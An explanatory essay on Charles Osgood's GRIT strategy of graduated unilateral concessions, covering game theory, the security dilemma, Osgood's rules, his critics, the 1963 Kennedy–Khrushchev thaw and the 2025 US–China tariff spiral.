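# Graduated reciprocal tension reduction (GRIT): small unilateral concessions as a way out of mutual escalation

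## Why do two sides keep escalating when both would gain by stopping?

Graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, is a strategy for getting two adversaries out of a cycle of retaliation. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it in 1962, with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. One side makes a small concession without waiting for an agreement, invites the other to reciprocate, and makes further concessions only as the other side does so.

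The tariff exchange between the United States and China in April 2025 was a cycle of this kind. On 2 April President Donald Trump ordered an additional duty of 34% on Chinese goods, and two days later China announced the same rate on all American imports. In his order of 8 April, published in the Federal Register as *Amendment to Reciprocal Tariffs and Updated Duties as Applied to Low-Value Imports* (2025), Trump called this retaliation and raised the American rate to 84%. China matched that the next day, and Trump went to 125% the same day in *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025). China reached 125% on 11 April and stopped there because it reckoned that American goods could no longer sell in China at such rates, as Bloomberg Law reported in *China Caps Tariffs on US at 125%, Calls Trump Levies a 'Joke'* (2025). Until then, the United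 States had responded to each Chinese match by raising its own rate again, so the tariffs could only rise.

The dispute brought nearly $600 billion of yearly two-way trade to a standstill, according to ARY News in *US, China reach deal to temporarily slash tariffs, easing slump fears*. After talks in Geneva in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the tariffs had been "the equivalent of an embargo, and neither side wants that" (Reuters, 2025). Under the *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), which Xinhua published, both governments removed all the tariffs they had added after the first 34%, suspended 24 points of that 34% for 90 days and kept the remaining 10.

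At Geneva, negotiators agreed on equal cuts and set one date for both sides. GRIT is meant for adversaries who cannot get that far, perhaps because talks have failed or because asking for them would look like surrender. One side begins with a unilateral initiative, a conciliatory act that it carries out without any agreement that the other will do the same. It announces the act beforehand and keeps it small enough that it could survive having misjudged the adversary. It hopes for reciprocation, a conciliatory act in answer, which may be of a different kind, and it sizes its next step by the response. Osgood's rules for choosing and ordering the steps are more exact than this outline. But if both sides would be better off after such an exchange, why does either need a strategy to start it?

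### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory's usual model of the trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In an arms race, cooperating might mean holding back and defecting might mean building. The customary payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
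| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Without making any error of logic, both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Not every costly standoff has this form, since a government that wanted high tariffs for their own sake would face no dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, in which both players like mutual cooperation best and gain nothing extra by exploiting a partner. They can still end up defecting, because each would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate, and if one player voices doubts about the other,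 the other has reason to doubt too. Two peaceful sides can therefore fall into the same trap through fear alone.

If the players meet only once, the prisoner's dilemma gives them no reason to cooperate. Repeated play can give them one, because a player's choice today can affect what the other does tomorrow. Axelrod (2000) calls this the "shadow of the future" and notes that it depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they knew which round was the last, each would defect in it because there would be no later rounds to consider. The same reasoning would then lead them to defect in the round before, and so on.

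The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. After three rounds the defector has 7, while steady cooperation would have earned 9, and the gap grows with each further round. A player who cares enough about later rounds therefore has reason to cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake cooperate forever.

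### One mistake and its echo

Real adversaries sometimes make a move they didn't intend or misread the other side's move, so that a cooperative act looks hostile or a hostile act looks cooperative. Such errors are called noise. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, gives the example of an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down. Their experiments showed that noise lowers cooperation when a partner plays strict tit-for-tat. Noise also occurs between states. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had used an outdated map and had meant to hit a Serbian government building.

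Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, trace what a single error does between two tit-for-tat players. Here is their sequence with the payoffs used above (C is cooperate, D is defect). In round 2, B defects by accident.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
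| B's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, A copies B's accidental defection, while B copies A's cooperation from round 2. In round 4 they swap, and B defects to punish A for retaliating while A cooperates again. They keep taking turns defecting indefinitely, although neither wanted to defect first. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of the earlier 3.

A second mistake makes things worse. Suppose that in round 7, when B should cooperate and A should defect, B defects by mistake again. Both have now defected in the same round, so each copies the other's defection in every later round and gets only 1 a round. Under tit-for-tat, a player returns to cooperation only after the other does, so neither goes first. A single cooperative move by A would not restore steady cooperation if A then went back to copying. B would answer it with cooperation in the same round that A punished B's last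 defection, and the alternating echo would start again. Each would then average 2.5 a round, which is better than 1 but less than the 3 from steady cooperation. To restore cooperation, A has to cooperate, take the 0, and cooperate again without retaliating. Whether A gains from this depends on how long the dealings will last and how likely B is to respond.

The two-move game cannot represent the climb in tariff rates, because its players can repeat a hostile act but not intensify it. For rates to climb, at least one side has to answer with more than it received, as the United States did in April 2025.

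Herrera and Kydd describe a version of tit-for-tat, called contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who defects by accident keeps cooperating while the other retaliates, so the quarrel ends after one round of punishment. But this works only if both players agree on who defected, and adversaries often do not. In their example, a government is fighting rebels who launch a big attack. The government concludes that a neighbouring state is arming them and retaliates. The neighbour, who sent nothing, regards the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Each side sincerely believes it is punishing the other's offence, so neither accepts the punishment and the retaliation continues.

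Herrera and Kydd ran a computer tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being botched and a 10% chance of being misread. Two contrite players averaged 2.17 a round against each other, barely above the 2 paid for mutual defection and far below the 5 paid for mutual cooperation. This is not an estimate for governments, because the error rates are high and the players follow fixed rules and cannot talk to each other. But it does show that contrition depends heavily on both sides agreeing about what happened. In the tariff dispute, each government presented its own increases as a response to the other's, and Trump called even his opening duties "reciprocal".

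### The spiral, and the fear of looking soft

The two sides often agree on the facts but disagree about what an act means. Military preparations are the standard example. Jervis calls it a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain regarded its large navy as necessary to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis points out that the British tended to overlook the threat their own navy posed to German trade and colonies in every quarrel. He also thinks Britain was partly right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain.

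When each side sees its own arms as defence and the other's as a threat, every precaution by one side gives the other a reason for a new one. This is a spiral, which Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines as a conflict process that feeds itself. Explaining the mechanism to people seems unlikely to stop a spiral on its own. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They prompted some respondents to think about considerations that scholars expect to calm such fears, including trade ties, nuclear weapons and the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. The prompts did not readily reduce respondents' sense of threat. However, the respondents were members of the public, and a survey prompt is much weaker than a visible concession by the adversary.

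Many people in government worry instead that restraint encourages war, by adding to aggressors' doubts that their opponents have the strength or will to resist. Jervis contrasted this deterrence model with the spiral model in a 1976 book. Van Evera observes in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that in both models, a state follows a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply. That policy is threats in the spiral model and concessions in the deterrence model.

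The right response to an adversary's build-up depends on its motive, but a frightened state and a greedy one can buy the same ships. A government that answers a frightened neighbour with more arms starts a spiral it could have avoided, while a greedy neighbour may respond to concessions by demanding more.

### Why neither side wants to go first

Exposure is how much a side stands to lose if the other exploits its concession. In the table of payoffs, a player already stuck in mutual defection risks only the difference between 1 and 0, but exposure can be enormous for a state that a surprise attack could destroy. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could take a relaxed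 view of disturbances on the Continent, whereas Austria, surrounded by strong powers, might be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown its intentions. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a concession that is safe under the other side's current government may not be safe under the next.

Scholars disagree about how much room the security dilemma leaves for cooperation. Jervis argues that the pressure to compete varies with circumstances, and that cooperation becomes easier when a state would suffer less from being exploited. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, a strategy like GRIT can at best soften a rivalry between great powers.

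A side that goes first may also lose its reputation for resolve, meaning others' belief that it will accept losses rather than give way. Even a minor concession may do serious harm if the adversary, or a third state watching, concludes that pressure works. Jervis thinks large powers have more to fear here, because a retreat that would seem normal for a small state looks like weakness in a large one and encourages others to prey on it. And a side that believes the other started the quarrel will feel, as Herrera and Kydd put it, that compromise means backing down to a bully.

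De-escalating can also lose leaders support at home. An experiment listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, conducted during a US–China trade war, found that presenting de-escalation as a win reduced the domestic backlash against the Chinese government. That benefit could disappear if the American side also claimed a win. The White House did so in 2025, when it titled its fact sheet on the Geneva tariff cuts *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*.

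A side that wants to stop can't prove it means well by announcing it, because an adversary planning to cheat would make the same announcement. A costly signal might persuade, since it is an act by which an insincere side would lose too much, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack. But the sacrifice that makes the signal believable also leaves the sender more exposed, so it has to be large enough to convince the other side and small enough for a frightened government to risk. Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on laboratory subjects in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2021). Costly signals shifted behaviour in the predicted direction, but the subjects cooperated significantly less often than predicted. Whether reassurance was possible also depended heavily on how much trust they had to begin with, and two sides lack that trust after a long run of retaliation.

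## What did Osgood propose?

To get around this problem, Osgood proposed that a government make many concessions instead of one large sacrifice. Each would be small enough that the government could bear the loss, and it would announce at the outset that they were all part of a single policy. One small step proves little to a distrustful adversary, but Osgood expected a long series of them, each carried out as promised, to be much harder to explain away.

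Charles Osgood (1916–1991) came to the subject from the psychology of language. He earned his doctorate at Yale in 1945 and spent most of his career at the University of Illinois, where he directed the Institute of Communications Research from 1957 to 1965. Psychologists know him best for the semantic differential, which measures a word's connotations by having people rate it on scales between opposites such as good and bad. He was president of the American Psychological Association in 1963–64. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes in an article on using GRIT between the United States and Russia that he also sat on the Social Science Advisory Board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

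Osgood developed the proposal over about three years. He published *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, followed by an 82-leaf typescript, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In a 1980 article he expanded his list of rules to ten. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), an essay for Dartmouth College's alumni magazine, gives ten rules with the reasons for each. In it, Osgood recalled noticing the initials GRIT while doodling at a conference. He generally disliked acronyms, but this one suggested the determination and patience that the strategy would need.

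### Mirror images

In October 1961 Osgood spoke at Harvard to Tocsin, a student group that campaigned for disarmament. According to the Harvard Crimson's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he said that every move in the Cold War produced a military reaction and a psychological "mirror image". Each camp's belligerence confirmed the other's picture of it as a bogeyman, and he thought disarmament talks looked futile in that atmosphere.

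Osgood's explanation was a habit of mind he called "psycho-logic", in which people handle ideas that fit together more easily than ideas that clash. In experiments, they produced sentences like "Tom is tall and strong" much faster than sentences like "Tom is tall but weak". Osgood thought the same preference shaped how nations see each other, so that if we are kind and fair, they must be cruel and unfair. Sending troops to a friendly country on the other side's border then seems acceptable when we do it and outrageous when they do. Because the experiments tested word pairing rather than foreign policy decisions, they illustrate his account of the Cold War more than they support it. But Jervis found the same double standard in British views of the German navy.

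Osgood argued that threats make the problem worse because stress strengthens habitual responses at the expense of unusual ones. A frightened government is therefore less likely to come up with the new idea it needs.

Reassuring words do little to change the image of a hostile enemy, since people expect a hostile power to lie. For example, Osgood said that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe the Soviet Union and China had become enemies and suspected a Communist trick. He told Harvard students that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them.

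Osgood proposed unilateral initiatives. His working definition covered any military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that was peaceful in itself and that the other side could use as a model for an equivalent step. He suggested that the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions so that the Soviet Union could see that no American first strike was coming.

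Osgood also cited a recent exchange between the two countries. In July 1960 the Soviet Union had shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and it held the two surviving crew members until January 1961. After their release, the new president, John F. Kennedy, repeated that American U-2 spy planes were no longer flying over Soviet territory. Osgood said this exchange had markedly changed the "editorial images" of both countries, presumably meaning how newspapers portrayed them. This is thin evidence for a strategy. By the time he spoke, East Germany had put up the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, so any change in tone had not carried over into policy.

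Osgood explained such disappointments in *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961). Both powers, he wrote, had been making tentative gestures for several years, and most had come to nothing. Governments had made them singly, with no consistent policy behind them, and had often used them as ammunition in the Cold War. They had not announced them beforehand or said what the other side might do in reply. His rules largely correct these faults.

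Osgood modeled his proposal on the arms race. In a deliberate escalation, as he describes it, one side acts without asking the other, each act provokes a response, and the steps gradually get larger. He proposed keeping this pattern but making each step lower tension. He called the result "an arms race in reverse", according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine that quoted several of his 1962 rules. The comparison is weak in one respect. Fear is enough to make a state respond to an adversary's new missiles, but a state has no equally urgent reason to respond when an adversary removes some.

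### The rules

The 1962 rules quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly already contain most of the strategy. Initiatives should become riskier only as the opponent reciprocates, vary in kind and place, and express a sincere intent to reduce tension. The initiator should announce them publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response. It should continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent doesn't reply immediately or events elsewhere raise tension. Until the announcement, the opponent should be unable to predict what the initiative will be or when and where it will come, presumably so that it cannot prepare to exploit the initiative. The later list does not include this rule.

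Bidgood observes that the ten rules of 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. The 1983 essay opens with the rules on security. Under rule 1, no initiative may reduce a country's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood thought the arsenal allowed a government to take limited risks, provided that it made clear the weapons were for striking back after an attack and kept only as many as deterrence required.

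Rule 2 protects the ability to answer a conventional attack with a proportionate conventional response. Without that ability, a government facing a local incursion might have to choose between giving in and nuclear war. Osgood wanted rough parity wherever the two sides confronted each other, but he thought they could maintain it with smaller forces. He proposed starting initiatives in the regions of least tension and reaching the most dangerous ones last.

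Under Rule 3, the next step can be larger if the opponent makes a genuine reply of suitable size; otherwise, it carries about the same risk as the last. Osgood thought this rule regulated the whole process, because a government takes larger risks only with an opponent that has given it reason to. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that good behaviour on small matters does not guarantee it on large ones, where the temptation to cheat is greater. An opponent could reciprocate small steps to draw out a large one. Rule 3 limits the damage from such a trick to the size of one step, but it provides no way to detect the trick in advance.

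Rule 4 is to vary the field and location of the concessions. A government that made all its concessions in nuclear submarines, or all of them in Europe, would gradually weaken itself there. Osgood also thought steady pressure in a single field would seem threatening and leave the opponent few ways to respond.

The next three rules concern how to get a response. Rule 5 requires the initiator to make its sincere intent plain, so Osgood concluded that a government cannot mix threats with conciliation. Threats arouse aggressive impulses and promises arouse friendly ones, so each destroys the credibility of the other. He therefore wanted a government to signal a complete change of policy at the start, then control it as tightly as a war so that no general or minister contradicted it. This is in tension with rule 1, since a nuclear arsenal is itself a standing threat. Osgood proposed presenting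 the arsenal openly as a means of retaliation and keeping it small, though an adversary may still see little difference between weapons for retaliation and weapons for attack.

Rule 6 is to announce each step publicly beforehand. Advance notice makes a unilateral act less unsettling, and presenting it as part of a declared policy influences how the opponent interprets it. Osgood warned against opening with a large, sudden step, because the opponent might see it as a loss of confidence and be encouraged to act more aggressively.

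Under Rule 7, the initiator should say explicitly that it hopes for a response but not specify which one, because a precise request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies punishment for refusing. Osgood's deeper reason was that he believed nothing softens an opponent's attitude as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating. He also wanted world opinion to press the opponent to respond, and in 1961 he had expected public opinion inside and outside the country to force it. These two ideas conflict, since a government that gives way to pressure may not feel that it has acted freely. Soviet public opinion could also put little pressure on a government that controlled the press.

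The remaining rules are meant to show that the initiative is genuine. Under rule 8, the initiator carries out each step on schedule whether or not the opponent has promised anything. This rule departs most clearly from ordinary bargaining, in which each side withholds its concession until the other commits. Osgood thought it acceptable because the initiator decides before announcing a step that it can accept the consequences.

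Rule 9 requires the initiator to persist for a considerable period even if no reply comes. Osgood compared the effect to the steady pounding of a nail, and he admitted that this rule raised the hackles of most military men.

Rule 10 requires initiatives to be as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible. Osgood suggested starting with acts whose meaning is obvious. He expected each side to resist inspections less as suspicion fell, which would make larger steps easier to verify.

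### One concession and three replies

Suppose A and B are hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons and troops along their border. A's government declares a policy of reducing tension. As its first step, it announces that on 1 June it will stop reconnaissance flights along a remote northern stretch of the border, and invites B to respond in any way it likes. B has promised nothing by 1 June, but A stops the flights anyway, and B can confirm this on its own radar.

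B might respond by freeing some of A's citizens from its prisons. This counts as reciprocation even though it has nothing to do with aircraft, because it has the same conciliatory purpose. A can then take a somewhat larger step, such as withdrawing a brigade from a quiet sector. If B moves some artillery back, A can act again without proposing anything, extending the withdrawals towards the tenser sectors while the two forces stay roughly equal.

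If B ignores the offer, or its newspapers call it a trick, A keeps the step in place, announces another of about the same size in a different field, perhaps easier visas for B's scientists, and repeats the invitation. Rule 9 does not set how long A should continue. Ten small, unanswered military concessions could add up to a large one, even if each was safe when A made it, so A has to set its own limit or choose steps it can undo. Matthew Bunn, summarizing the strategy in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), writes that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security, yet large and indisputable enough to show that something has changed.

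B might instead seize a border post on the stretch that A no longer watches. A still has its conventional forces, so it can retake the post with a proportionate response. It can also resume the flights. Under the 1962 rule on persistence, A would continue its initiatives elsewhere, so the scientists would keep their visas. But B may take the fighting as proof that the friendly policy was a cover, and rule 5 forbids such mixed signals. Osgood's ten rules leave A able to resist, but they do not cover how A can do so and still be believed as a peacemaker. A strictly limited response probably has the best chance of keeping A believable, especially if A said when it declared the policy that it would defend itself.

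### Disarmament, negotiation and tit-for-tat

Critics often confused GRIT with unilateral disarmament, in which one side rapidly dismantles its whole military, or at least its nuclear weapons, whatever the other side does. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the American sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished the two. Supporters of unilateral disarmament also expect the adversary to follow, but they have nothing to fall back on if it does not. A side using GRIT keeps a deterrent throughout and makes large concessions only after the adversary has responded to smaller ones.

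Horowitz distinguished both from unilateral arms limitation, in which a country restricts its own forces under a published plan and often states what it will do if another country takes advantage. Osgood's ten rules do not require such a warning. A warning that described only a defensive response would fit the rules fairly well, but a broader threat would break rule 5.

A government using GRIT acts first and lets an exchange develop, unlike negotiators, who exchange commitments before they act, as the American and Chinese governments did at Geneva. Osgood thought the strategy could give negotiations momentum they otherwise lacked, and he wrote that it was "more like courtship than marriage", according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Because the two sides have agreed on nothing, B would break no promise if it never responded to the end of the flights.

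A tit-for-tat player stops cooperating as soon as the other defects, but under Rule 9 a GRIT player continues for a while. The GRIT player therefore makes the second cooperative move that ends the echo of retaliation after a mistake. A GRIT player also announces its moves, varies their size and accepts a different kind of concession in return, none of which is possible in the simple two-move game.

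Against an opponent that never cooperates, a patient player loses more than a tit-for-tat player. With the payoffs used earlier, each unanswered act of cooperation earns 0 instead of 1. A tit-for-tat player loses that point once and then defects, while a player who made ten full concessions would lose ten points. If each concession were a tenth of the size, and the loss shrank in proportion, ten of them would lose one point in total, the same as tit-for-tat. Small concessions therefore limit the loss from persisting, but an opponent also learns less from each one.

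### Etzioni's gradualism

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni published a similar strategy, gradualism, in *The Hard Way to Peace*, which also came out in 1962. Waskow reviewed it together with Osgood's book in *Disarmament as a Special Case in Military Strategy*. Etzioni too began with limited unilateral gestures that did not depend on a reply, in order to build communication and trust. But he had a more definite goal, in which arms control would stop the acquisition of more weapons as a stage towards abolishing them. Osgood's rules govern how each step is taken and preserve a minimum nuclear deterrent.

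Osgood and Etzioni also differed on the order of cuts. Etzioni told a Harvard audience in February 1962 that conventional arms should be cut before nuclear arms because conventional weapons were the instruments of armed subversion, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Gradualist Stresses Synchronized Peace*. He was speaking of cuts by both sides. If only one side gave up its conventional forces, it could answer a local attack only with nuclear weapons or not at all. Osgood's second rule guards against this.

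Etzioni was less hopeful about persuading the public directly. He considered it hopeless to educate the American people, because the peace movement lacked the resources, or to influence senators, who responded only to powerful groups. He wanted to work through organizations such as churches and unions, where ordinary voters could support peace without embarrassment.

### Horowitz's objections

Horowitz's main complaint was that advocates of unilateral initiatives expected Moscow to follow an American lead because they assumed the American and Soviet systems were converging. He replied that two countries could come to want similar goods and still be rivals, and that peaceful coexistence might even intensify the struggle. The objection is stronger against Etzioni, who did expect the two sides to find more common ground. GRIT only requires the opponent to prefer a mutual reduction in danger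 to the present level, and two ideological enemies can share that preference. If the opponent doesn't share it, the initiator should find out while its concessions are still small, unless the opponent is playing along to gain a larger one.

Horowitz also thought the strategy presumed that altruism is as strong as self-interest. This criticism doesn't apply to Osgood's version, in which the initiator always keeps its ability to defend itself and makes larger concessions only when the other side reciprocates. Horowitz was discussing Osgood alongside the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the political scientist Mulford Sibley, and some of his criticisms fit their arguments better.

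His objection about officials under stress was stronger. He doubted that a policy of extreme rationality could succeed among leaders whose irrational positions had hardened over years of Cold War. Osgood agreed that fear makes people rigid and meant GRIT to reduce that fear. But the government that starts GRIT must first overcome its own rigidity, and Osgood offered no method for this, only a hope for enlightened leaders.

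Horowitz wanted to keep unilateral initiatives, and he credited them with some of the progress the two powers had made by 1965. But he thought bilateral steps should come first, including annual cuts in arms spending by set amounts, a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and joint scientific research. He argued that initiatives would be more feasible once negotiations had improved relations. A defender of GRIT could reply that adversaries able to agree on those steps would have little need for it. Still, Horowitz's order may well be safer where talks are already under way.

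His remaining objection was that the Cold War had become useful at home. It motivated citizens and sustained the political system in the United States, and probably in the Soviet Union, and arms workers depended on it for their jobs. Starting with initiatives that threaten few jobs, such as cultural exchanges, only postpones the conflict until the steps reach weapons production. Osgood expected resistance at home and accused the arms industry of timing its scare campaigns to coincide with debates in Congress.

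He had already met some of that resistance in 1962, when Republicans attacked *The Liberal Papers*, a collection of essays on foreign policy that included one of his. In it he argued that emotional distortions had led American policymakers to see a complex world in black and white. Time's *Throwing the Book* (1962) replied that the book's contributors also oversimplified, by seeing the two sides as similar shades of grey. The essays had grown out of a project by a group of Democratic congressmen, but according to Time, some Democrats in Congress disowned the book once it came under attack and treated it like a criminal conspiracy.

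## Did the strategy work between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963?

The year after Osgood's book came out, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a series of conciliatory moves that looked much like his strategy. The exchange began with a speech by President Kennedy at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. That crisis had ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles he had sent to Cuba. Within eight weeks of the speech, the two countries had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

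Bidgood presents the thaw as a case of GRIT, and Bunn (2023) writes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. But negotiators had made much of the progress before Kennedy spoke, and Khrushchev had several reasons of his own to want better relations.

### The moves, from June 1963 to April 1964

Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Most of the dates in the table come from *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned from MIT.

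| Date | Move | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy halts atmospheric tests | Unilateral, on condition that others refrain |
| 15 June | Khrushchev praises the speech and reportedly stops building strategic bombers | Reciprocal |
| 20 June | Both sides sign an agreement on a "hotline" between their governments | Negotiated |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a test ban that leaves out underground tests | Concession within a negotiation |
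| 25 July to 5 August | The three powers initial and then sign the test ban treaty | Negotiated |
| September | Soviet media hold back criticism of American underground tests | Unilateral, unannounced |
| 19–20 September | The Soviet Union offers to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and Kennedy agrees to talks | Unilateral offer, reciprocal answer |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union | Negotiated |
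| 17 October | The UN General Assembly endorses the understanding on orbital weapons | Negotiated, not binding |
| 13 December | Khrushchev announces a cut in the military budget and a possible cut in troops | Unilateral |
| 20 April 1964 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each pledge to produce less fissile material | Parallel pledges after private talks |

Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and on 15 June Khrushchev praised it in Pravda. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, he also ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers that day. Clemens and Griffiths record the praise but not the order, so the evidence for the bomber halt is thinner. The halt would also have been a small concession. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), the main volume of the same study, reports that by 1963 the Soviet strategic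 force consisted mainly of land-based missiles, then of missile submarines, and to a much smaller degree of aircraft.

Kennedy's halt also gave up little. Neither country had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, so he was publicly committing to an existing pause. The United States could go on testing underground, where the Soviet government indirectly acknowledged that the Americans were ahead. The small risk fits Osgood's advice on how to start, but it made the halt weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since a government that planned to race ahead underground could have made the same promise. The Soviet Union did not formally announce a halt of its own, but it also refrained from testing.

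Bunn also describes the Soviet government turning off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear Kennedy on the Voice of America. That may not have been a reply to the speech. Clemens and Griffiths date the end of the jamming to May and June, so the change had probably begun before he spoke. Work on the hotline had certainly begun by then, because the Soviet delegate at the disarmament conference in Geneva had accepted the American proposal on 5 April.

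Khrushchev's offer of 2 July was more substantial. In the autumn of 1962 his government had been willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but only if both sides also stopped testing underground, without inspection, while they negotiated a complete ban. He now dropped that condition and asked instead for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. After the first day of the Moscow talks his negotiators stopped emphasizing the pact, and they eventually settled for a promise that the three governments would consult their allies about it. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that he gave up a demand the Soviet Union had held to for five years and got only a temporary change of mood in return. That is too harsh, since the treaty also restrained American testing, but he did concede more than Kennedy.

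The United States resumed underground tests almost as soon as the treaty was signed, giving Soviet propagandists an easy target. On 4 September Moscow broadcast a statement in which J. D. Bernal, president of the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, called the tests "an affront to humanity". Soviet news agencies then received orders not to publish it, and Soviet media apparently did not criticize the tests again until 12 October. Bloomfield and colleagues think the Soviet leaders did not want to make things harder for Kennedy while the treaty was before the Senate. If so, their restraint was a concession, but nobody announced it, and Washington could easily have missed it.

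In June the Soviet delegate in Geneva had rejected a draft treaty on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his government would agree to keep them out. Kennedy accepted talks the next day, and on 17 October the General Assembly approved by acclamation a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither side had to scrap any weapons or admit inspectors, and the ban became binding only with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

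Bunn describes the later cuts in fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), military spending and front-line troops in Central Europe as unilateral steps. Neither side verified them or negotiated them in detail, though the governments consulted informally about each one. Khrushchev spoke of a policy of mutual example. Clemens and Griffiths, however, write that private negotiations among Washington, London and Moscow led to the fissile material pledges. Either way, each government had a good idea of what the others would announce, which removed much of the risk a first mover takes under GRIT.

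### Etzioni's experiment

Amitai Etzioni, who had published his own theory of gradualism in 1962, gave the episode its best-known name in "The Kennedy Experiment", a 1967 article in the *Western Political Quarterly*. He regarded the months after the speech as a partial test of the idea that small, mostly psychological gestures could lower tension enough to make agreements possible. His evidence was the order of events, in which each side responded to the other's gestures. Some responses were on unrelated issues. On 11 June, for example, the Soviet Union stopped blocking the dispatch of UN observers to Yemen, and three days later the United States dropped its objection to full status for the Hungarian delegation at the UN.

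That evidence is weaker than it looks. A day is very little time for a government to change its policy on Yemen in response to a speech, and two governments that deal with each other on dozens of issues will always do some friendly things close together by chance. Etzioni also had a stake in the result, since he was testing a theory much like his own.

Critics had warned that the Soviet Union would exploit American gestures, but in Etzioni's account of what went wrong, the Soviet government answered them and then began to offer initiatives of its own. In a passage quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, he writes that Washington then had to reciprocate or weaken the new mood, but if it kept reciprocating, "it could lose control of the experiment". He adds that the administration thought hopes in the West were running too high, that allies, especially West Germany, objected more and more bitterly,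 and that the approaching election year made the administration reluctant to go further.

Osgood wanted the opponent to choose its own response, so an opponent that starts making offers is a sign that GRIT is working. But the government that began the process may not welcome those offers, because it no longer decides what comes next or how fast. The Clinton St. Quarterly concludes that the superpowers preferred negotiated arms control because they could limit its results, and that initiatives would therefore need steady pressure from an independent public movement. That is a lot to infer from one autumn, but Osgood's rules on security do leave out the risk that a militarily harmless concession will start a process the government making it doesn't want to continue.

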